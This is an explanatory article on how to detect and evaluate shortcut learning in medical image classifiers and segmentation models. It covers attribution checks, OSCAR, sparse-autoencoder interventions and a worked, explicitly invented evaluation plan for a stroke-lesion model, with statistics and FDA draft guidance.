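An attribution map can overlap well with an expert's mask and still misdescribe the model. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) treats such overlap as a measure of plausibility, meaning how sensible the map looks to an expert. The usual check is to replace parts of the image and see whether the output changes most where the map is strongest. In *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification* (2025), which examined a classifier of brain haemorrhages, the best of seven methods had a correlation of only 0.49 with the effect of blanking single pixels.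 For segmentation, *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) found that a gradient method performed worse than one that alters regions and measures the change in Dice. But replacing pixels can distort a medical image, so these checks have the same weakness as edit tests without controls.

Another common check is to scramble the network's weights and confirm that the map changes. A change shows that the map depends on what the network has learned, but the map may still not reveal what that is. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), the maps for brain tumour classifiers changed once the researchers had scrambled the deeper layers. Yet the maps often missed small tumours, and for transformer-based models they often highlighted the image border.

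### The right region and the wrong feature

Even if a map is faithful and highlights exactly the structure a clinician would examine, the model may be using the wrong property of that structure. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in eye photographs, after finding a more obvious problem in chest X-rays. Both experiments tested classifiers rather than segmentation models.

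In the X-ray experiment, networks were trained on images with a box around the lungs blacked out. On test images masked the same way, the networks had an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs found just 2 of the 35 conditions present. Some of the networks' success could be legitimate, since fluid may show outside the blacked-out box, but it is hard to say what legitimate sign of pneumonia would remain.

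The first results on the eye photographs were reassuring. Doctors check for glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly how much of the disc is taken up by its central hollow, the cup. The AUC was 0.58 or lower with the disc blacked out, which is close to guessing, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. However, an attribution map for a photograph with glaucoma highlighted both the disc and the edges of the eye, which look different in each of the three cameras used.

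Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.00. The cup and disc had not changed, so the network must have responded to the size of the visible area or to the extra ring of tissue. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma and varies between populations, so a model that uses it could do worse for some populations.

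This is good evidence about the network trained on cut-out discs, but weaker evidence about the one trained on full photographs, where no black border marks the edge of the disc.

The same limit applies to segmentation. When TotalSegmentator labels a spleen in an ordinary scan, an attribution map centred on the spleen would look correct, but it could not show whether the model had recognised the organ by its tissue or by its position in the body. Only the mirrored scans revealed the difference. Cues such as noise or contrast are even harder to detect with a map, because they have no single location to highlight.

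### Comparing maps across a dataset

Most researchers inspect maps one image at a time, which makes it easy to notice the examples that fit a suspicion. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present a more systematic method called OSCAR. It tests whether a classifier emphasises the same regions as a model that predicts a recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex:

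1. Take the model under audit, and train two others. One learns the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex. The other learns to predict sex.
2. Compute an attribution map from each model for every test image, divide the maps into regions, and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Use the balanced model's ranking to predict the other two by linear regression. Correlate the parts of those two rankings that it fails to predict.

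The result is a partial correlation, which is high if the audited model and the sex predictor rank regions similarly in ways that the diagnosis does not explain. For example, a region raises the correlation if both rank it much higher than the balanced model's ranking would predict.

In one experiment, the training set had 4,975 X-rays of women with pleural effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of men with it and 25 of women without it. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more X-rays of men with effusion and women without it. In a similar experiment with brain MRI and Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89.

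Another of their measurements confirms that information inside a network does not necessarily affect its decisions. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal features of the skewed X-ray model with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.91, although the balanced model did much better on its worst-served group of patients.

OSCAR was less successful at locating the shortcut in medical images. Achara and colleagues used its maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions in trained models. On photographs of faces, where the attribute was gender and the label was hair colour, this raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 21 to 75 per cent in one network. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 26 to 30 per cent in one network and fell from 35 to 33 per cent in the other. The researchers suggest that the signs of sex are spread across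 an X-ray and that effusions do not always appear in the same place.

The method requires a recorded attribute, enough patients for a balanced training set, and images that are aligned with one another. Any faults in the attribution maps also affect its results. Applying it to segmentation would mean choosing one output per image to explain. It might work better for organs, which have a usual position, than for lesions that can appear anywhere.

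### Changing a feature inside the network

A researcher can change something inside the network and see what happens to the mask, instead of estimating what influenced it. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (ICML 2026) did this with brain tumour models in *Med-SegLens*.

Between input and output, a network represents an image as lists of numbers called activations. A single number often plays a part in several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations h as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original:

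z = TopK(hW + b), ĥ = zW′ + b′.

TopK keeps only the strongest features, in this case an average of 32 at a time. Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ to make the rebuilt activations ĥ as close as possible to h. Ideally, each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing, such as the swelling beside a tumour. Ahmed and colleagues labelled the features automatically by measuring where in the brain each was active.

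To test a feature, they multiplied its value by a chosen strength or added a constant to it, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of the network to produce the mask. This is more specific than the method of Le and colleagues, who replaced the statistics of whole feature maps.

In one study, the same network design was trained separately on images from adults with glioma, children with glioma, patients from sub-Saharan Africa with glioma, and healthy people. About 59 per cent of the features in the adult model had a close match in the children's model, and 43 per cent in the sub-Saharan African model. Changing features specific to the adult model strongly affected its Dice score on adults. Changing features common to all the models, or randomly chosen features as a control, had little effect.

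The researchers then tried to repair bad masks. The first three rows below give mean Dice scores for the 60 worst cases in each group. The last two give Dice scores for oedema when a model trained on one group segmented cases from the other. The output filters are two standard methods that delete small fragments or uncertain areas from a finished mask.

| Test | Unchanged model | Output filters | Changed features |
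|---|---|---|---|
| Worst adult cases | 25.3 | 25.7–27.5 | 43.0 |
| Worst child cases | 58.8 | 47.4–47.5 | 62.0 |
| Worst African cases | 59.2 | 55.7–56.4 | 63.8 |
| Adult model on children, oedema | 39.4 | 39.6–60.0 | 74.2 |
| Children's model on adults, oedema | 45.2 | 22.0–45.1 | 49.3 |

*Med-SegLens* recovered 70.6 per cent of failures in adults, 60.0 per cent in children and 63.3 per cent in the African patients. The figure of about 70 per cent in its plain-language summary is the result for adults.

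The largest improvement came from turning down the oedema features when the adult model segmented children's scans. The proportion of the model's oedema markings that were correct rose from 22 to 74 per cent, while the Dice score for dead tissue in the tumour fell from 59.6 to 57.5.

The researchers' intervention is stronger evidence than an attribution map. A map can highlight a region that has no effect on the mask, but if changing a feature changes the mask, the network's output depends on that feature, at least for changes of the size tested. Changing random features had only a weak effect, so it is unlikely that an arbitrary change would have altered the mask as much.

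Turning down features that promote oedema will help any model that marks too much of it, whatever the reason, so the improvement does not show that the feature caused the original error. Requiring a higher score before a voxel counts as oedema might help in the same way, but the two output filters do not test that. The adult model could have relied on a misleading cue, or it could simply have learned to mark the amount of oedema that is usual in adults.

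The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues tried strengths from −100 to 100 and compared them using the reference masks, which a hospital would not have for a new patient. They acknowledge this and suggest choosing the strength from signs such as the model's uncertainty or the volume of the predicted lesion. Very large changes may push the network into states that no real scan produces.

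Feature labels also need care, because a feature that is active over oedema might be responding to brightness, texture or typical position, the same ambiguity that the optic disc raised. Nor does a feature's activity show how much it influences the segmentation. On 100 adult cases, tumour-related features made up 28.8 per cent of the activity in SegFormer, the transformer-based network in the main experiments, and only 2.8 per cent in a U-Net. The U-Net could still have relied on those features to find tumours, because most of a brain scan is background and a few weakly active features can decide where the tumour is.

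A researcher could connect a feature to a specific cue by combining this method with an edit test. For the drain-dependent pneumothorax model, the researcher would paint out the drain, note which features change, and rerun the edited image with those features restored to their original values. If the missing mask comes back, the drain was acting through those features. As a control, the researcher would restore the same number of other features. If a model turns out to compare the two hemispheres, repeating the procedure with the edit to the opposite hemisphere could show which features carry the comparison.

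## Planning an evaluation that can reveal a shortcut

Tracing a cue through a network's features is worthwhile only if the cue changes the predicted masks. A developer with a limited budget has to decide which cues to test, how many patients to test them on, and what result would count as a failure.

Suppose a company has trained a network to outline stroke lesions on brain MRI. The network has a mean Dice score of 0.86 on 200 test patients from the same two hospitals as the training patients. The company wants to sell the network to hospitals that will run it on everyone with a suspected stroke. The company and all results below are invented.

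### Starting from named suspicions

Each test for a shortcut has to vary a particular cue, so asking whether the model uses "a shortcut" is too vague. The developers could instead work with a radiologist to write a short list of cues the model might be using. The radiologist will know which of these a careful reader of the images also uses, and which patients lack each cue.

| Suspected cue | Patients in whom it fails | Test | Result that counts against the model |
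|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the opposite hemisphere | Those with lesions at matching points on both sides | Paste a mirrored copy of the lesion opposite it. Control: paste the copy elsewhere in that hemisphere | Dice effect above 0.05 |
| Scanner (most training patients with a lesion were scanned in the emergency department) | Stroke patients scanned on the outpatient machine | Crossed test set with all four combinations of scanner and lesion or no lesion | Correct about the presence of a lesion in at least 10 percentage points fewer patients in the unusual combinations |
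| Upright, centred head | Those who cannot lie straight | Rotate the scan and reference mask by 15 degrees. Control: rotate the scan and turn it back, which blurs it slightly | Dice effect above 0.05 |

A cue can probably wait if nobody can fill in the second column for it. The limits in the last column are judgements, and the radiologist can help set them by saying how large an error would change a patient's treatment. The mean effect could be small even if a few lesions vanish completely, so the company also counts those lesions.

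Khan and colleagues propose a similar practice for designing models. Their "knowledge card" records the properties of a dataset, the failures to expect from those properties, and the measures that would reveal those failures. For the thin, branching vessels of the retina, for example, they recommend measuring whether the vessels stay connected. A dataset audit like that of Drenkow and colleagues could add cues that the team missed. If the program also took a caption, the list would need a row for each kind of information in the caption.

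### Measuring the effect of an edit

For the first suspicion, the company picks 60 patients with a single lesion well away from the midline. It scores the model on each patient's original scan (D₀), on the scan with the mirrored lesion (D_edit) and on the scan with the displaced copy (D_control), counting only the hemisphere with the original lesion. The effect is the loss under the edit minus the loss under the control edit:

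effect = (D₀ − D_edit) − (D₀ − D_control) = D_control − D_edit.

The original score cancels out, but the company still needs it to see how much the control edit costs by itself.

Here are five of the 60 patients.

| Patient | Original | Control edit | Mirrored lesion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
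| D | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The mean loss is 0.15 under the edit and 0.03 under the control, so the mean effect is 0.12. That figure isn't typical of any of the five patients, because four lose 0.05 or less and patient D loses most of the outline. D's lesion may be so faint that the model can't find it without the comparison, or the edit may have gone wrong in that scan. Someone should check the scan to find out which.

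Comparing each patient's two edited scans with each other is more precise than comparing two separate groups of patients, because some lesions are harder to outline than others whatever the edit. Suppose Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across patients under either edit, and a patient's two scores have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the effect is then

√(2 × 0.20² × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.09,

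and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean effect in 60 patients is about ±0.02. With two separate groups of 60, it would be about ±0.07. The advantage shrinks if the edit hits a few patients much harder than the rest, as it did patient D. If the effects themselves have a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval is ±0.05. Assume that this is the case here and that the mean over all 60 patients is also 0.12. The interval then runs from 0.07 to 0.17.

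These calculations work less well when the effects are very uneven. The bootstrap is a common alternative that needs no formula for the spread:

1. Draw 60 patients at random from the 60, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean effect in this new sample.
3. Repeat this many times. Rassekh used 5,000 repetitions for the mirror stress test.
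4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the means.

If the company had only the five patients in the table, about a third of the samples would leave out patient D, and the mean effect in those samples could not exceed 0.05. The interval would be very wide, as it should be when the result depends mainly on one patient.

The bootstrap has to resample patients, not images or lesions. If the company pastes the lesion copy in three slightly different ways for each patient, it has 180 results from the same 60 patients. Treating those results as independent could make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns against this mistake and suggests the bootstrap as one way to avoid it.

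Duplicate images cause the same problem and are easy to overlook. To find them, Nataraj and colleagues shrank their images to 64 × 64 pixels and looked for pairs with a correlation above 0.98. They also found that 55 of the 60 images in one colonoscopy test set appeared in another, so a pooled score would count them twice. Rassekh noticed a probable duplicate when two CT scans gave identical results in both models.

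### Finding enough patients from rare groups

Edited scans are artificial, so the plan also needs real patients who lack the cue. If 5 per cent of patients have lesions on both sides, the company's 200 test scans will contain about 10 of them. The 95 per cent interval for their mean Dice score is

mean ± t × SD / √n,

where t is 2.26 for 10 patients and 1.98 for 100. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.20 and a mean of 0.75.

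| Patients with lesions on both sides | Interval | Range | Failure rate still plausible if no mask fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.14 | 0.61–0.89 | Up to 26% |
| 100 | ±0.04 | 0.71–0.79 | Up to 3% |

With 100 patients, the company can tell whether the model does as well on this group as it does overall or far worse, but with 10 it cannot. If a share p of masks fail completely, the chance of seeing no failures in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column gives the p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For 10 patients, p is about 26 per cent, so ten good masks in a row are weak evidence of safety.

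The company would need about 2,000 randomly chosen patients to get 100 with lesions on both sides. Searching old radiology reports for them is much quicker, but it will miss anyone whose second lesion the radiologist overlooked. The first suspicion concerns only lesions at matching points. If 30 of the 100 patients have those, the interval for this smaller group is about ±0.07. Their lesions may also differ in size from other patients' lesions, as in the ATLAS data, so the company should compare lesions of similar size.

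Deliberate sampling changes the overall mean, which then needs correcting. Suppose the model scores 0.87 on 190 patients with lesions on one side and 0.67 on 100 with lesions on both. A plain average over all 290 is 0.80. Weighting each group by its true share of patients gives

0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.86,

which is the score the company started with.

### Fixing the criteria and the threshold in advance

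Before running the tests, the company writes down how it will classify each result. For the Dice effects, a test is positive if the whole interval lies above 0.05, negative if it lies below 0.05, and inconclusive otherwise. The result with an interval from 0.07 to 0.17 is positive. An effect of 0.04 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07 would be inconclusive, and writing the rule down first makes it harder for someone who wants to sell the program to call that result negative.

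Writing the rule first matters because a large evaluation produces many results to choose from. If a model does equally well on every group and the company makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A researcher hoping to find a shortcut could report only that result, while a developer could try several edits and report only the one with the smallest effect. Naming one main comparison for each suspicion, and labelling the rest as exploratory, limits both kinds of selective reporting.

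A rule written in advance can still be bad, as Rassekh's first one was, so it is worth testing on a few spare scans. Rassekh reported both that rule and its replacement, which is good practice, but did not register the replacement publicly, so readers cannot check when it was written. A dated public record would let them check and would take the company almost no effort.

The plan should also set, before testing, the threshold that turns the network's scores into a mask. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies of networks that learn what healthy brains look like and mark whatever differs. In several cases, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest Dice score on the test set. Mahé and colleagues regard these Dice scores as optimistic upper bounds.

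The best-scoring of several thresholds on a test set always scores at least as high as one chosen from them beforehand. Suppose the company's model scores 0.83 on the test set with a threshold of 0.5, 0.84 with 0.4 and 0.86 with 0.3. If 0.5 had scored best on separate validation images, the result to report is 0.83. The extra 0.03 comes from using the test patients' reference masks to choose the threshold, and part of it may be luck that will not recur in new patients. The company should therefore first check how it arrived at its 0.86.

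Tuning the threshold can also hide the failure that an external test set is supposed to reveal. If the network's scores are all lower on a new scanner, a lower threshold may restore the masks. But a hospital without reference masks could not find that threshold.

### Reading the results together

The edit test and the score for real patients can disagree, and the disagreement is informative.

| Edit test | Dice in real patients who lack the cue | Likely explanation | Next step |
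|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Low | The model uses the cue and probably fails these patients because of it | Retrain and retest, or exclude these patients from the intended use |
| Positive | Normal | The model uses the cue but can manage without it in these patients, or the edit was unrealistic | Inspect the edited scans and check that the patients really lack the cue |
| Negative | Low | Another cause, such as smaller lesions, or an edit that left part of the cue in place | Compare lesions of similar size and test other suspicions |
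| Negative | Normal | No sign of this shortcut at the size tested | Go on to the next suspicion |
| Large loss under both the edit and the control | Either | The model does badly on edited scans | Improve the edit |
| Inconclusive | Either | Too few patients, or very uneven effects | Add patients and look at individual scans |

The second row, a positive edit test with a normal subgroup score, is the easiest to read too optimistically. The subgroup score could be normal because most of the real patients have old, bright lesions that the model can recognise without any comparison, while the edit test also included faint ones. A company with this result should look for patients with faint matching lesions before it concludes that the shortcut is harmless.

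If an edit test is negative, an attribution map that highlights the opposite hemisphere does not make it positive, though the map may help in choosing a better edit. A low score on an external test set, such as one from an outside hospital, does not make it positive either.

### What current guidance asks for

The company could follow the best-known guidance closely without ever running an edit test.

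*Metrics Reloaded* (final version 2024) is a guide to choosing measures that suit the task. Following it should make bad masks easier to notice, but the identical-masks argument implies that no measure of the masks alone shows which cue a model used.

CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, lists what a paper should report. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* applies the latest version, from 2024. The checklist's items include how the researchers defined the reference standard and separated training from test data, how much the experts disagreed, and what sample size the researchers intended.

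*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* distinguishes complete reporting from sound methods, and the two can differ widely. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI studies of dental X-rays, the studies met an average of 73.3 per cent of the items on the CLAIM reporting checklist, yet none had tested its model on external data. Few reported robustness analyses, the most natural place for an edit test. None of these reviews lists a test for shortcuts as a CLAIM item.

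The FDA comes closest. Its draft warns that a model can learn to recognise a scanner or a ruler in the picture instead of the disease, and that this is particularly hard to notice if the test data have the same pattern. For companies that want to sell AI-based devices in the United States, the draft recommends:

- test data from sites other than those that supplied the development data, which the company's 200 patients do not satisfy
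- success criteria and a statistical plan written before the study, with no adjustment of the model in response to the test results
- results for subgroups, including different hospitals and imaging equipment as well as age, sex, race and ethnicity
- confidence intervals, so that a company whose goal is 0.80 has to show that the lower end of the interval exceeds 0.80, not just the mean
- an assessment of how well the model copes with reasonably foreseeable changes in its input, where the risk warrants it.

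An edit test could form part of the last item, but the FDA's recommendations on validation do not mention one. The FDA also does not require enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result unless a company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks only for a reasonable number, so ten patients with lesions on both sides might be acceptable.

The draft also covers rejected scans, which could spoil the company's plan. Some programs reject scans as poor quality, and those scans may be the difficult ones. If the program rejected 10 of the 200 scans and scored 0.86 on the rest, counting the rejected scans as zero would give 0.86 × 190 / 200 = 0.82. The FDA suggests a worst-case calculation of this kind.

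None of this is binding. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and marked it "Not for implementation". In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October that a final version was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### The cost, and a smaller plan

Developers can reasonably object that such an evaluation is expensive and that there is always another possible shortcut to test. A university group with one doctoral student cannot test every cue, and the money might do more good if spent on more varied training images.

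The computing takes little time, however. Rassekh's full-resolution runs of TotalSegmentator took about 160 seconds per scan for two predictions on one graphics processor. At that speed, the company could run 60 patients through four versions of each scan (the original, the two edits above and a healthy replacement) in under five and a half hours. The edits leave the original lesion unchanged, so they need no new reference masks. Creating realistic edits takes more work, and a radiologist has to check them.

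Patients with rare conditions are the most expensive to add. To go from 10 patients with lesions on both sides to 100, the company has to find 90 more and pay experts to outline their lesions. At half an hour per patient, the outlining alone takes 45 hours.

A minimal plan could keep these parts:

- a written list of suspicions, agreed with a radiologist
- a threshold and criteria fixed before anyone sees the test results
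- scores for individual patients, with a close look at the 20 worst masks and what those patients have in common
- test patients from at least one outside hospital
- one edit test, with its control, for the cue that would do the most harm.

Thirty patients may be enough for the edit test if the company only wants to catch large effects. If the effects varied as much as those above, the interval would be ±0.07, and a mean effect of 0.12 would just miss the criterion for a positive result. The company could then add patients if its plan had allowed for a second round and for the added chance of a false alarm from testing twice.

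The company can postpone retraining experiments and studies of internal features until an edit test result justifies them. Patients with lesions on both sides are rare, but they are harder to leave out of the evaluation. If the company cannot find enough of them, it should tell hospitals that it has not established how well the program works for these patients. The hospitals can then decide whether to have a radiologist check every mask or to use the program only for other patients.
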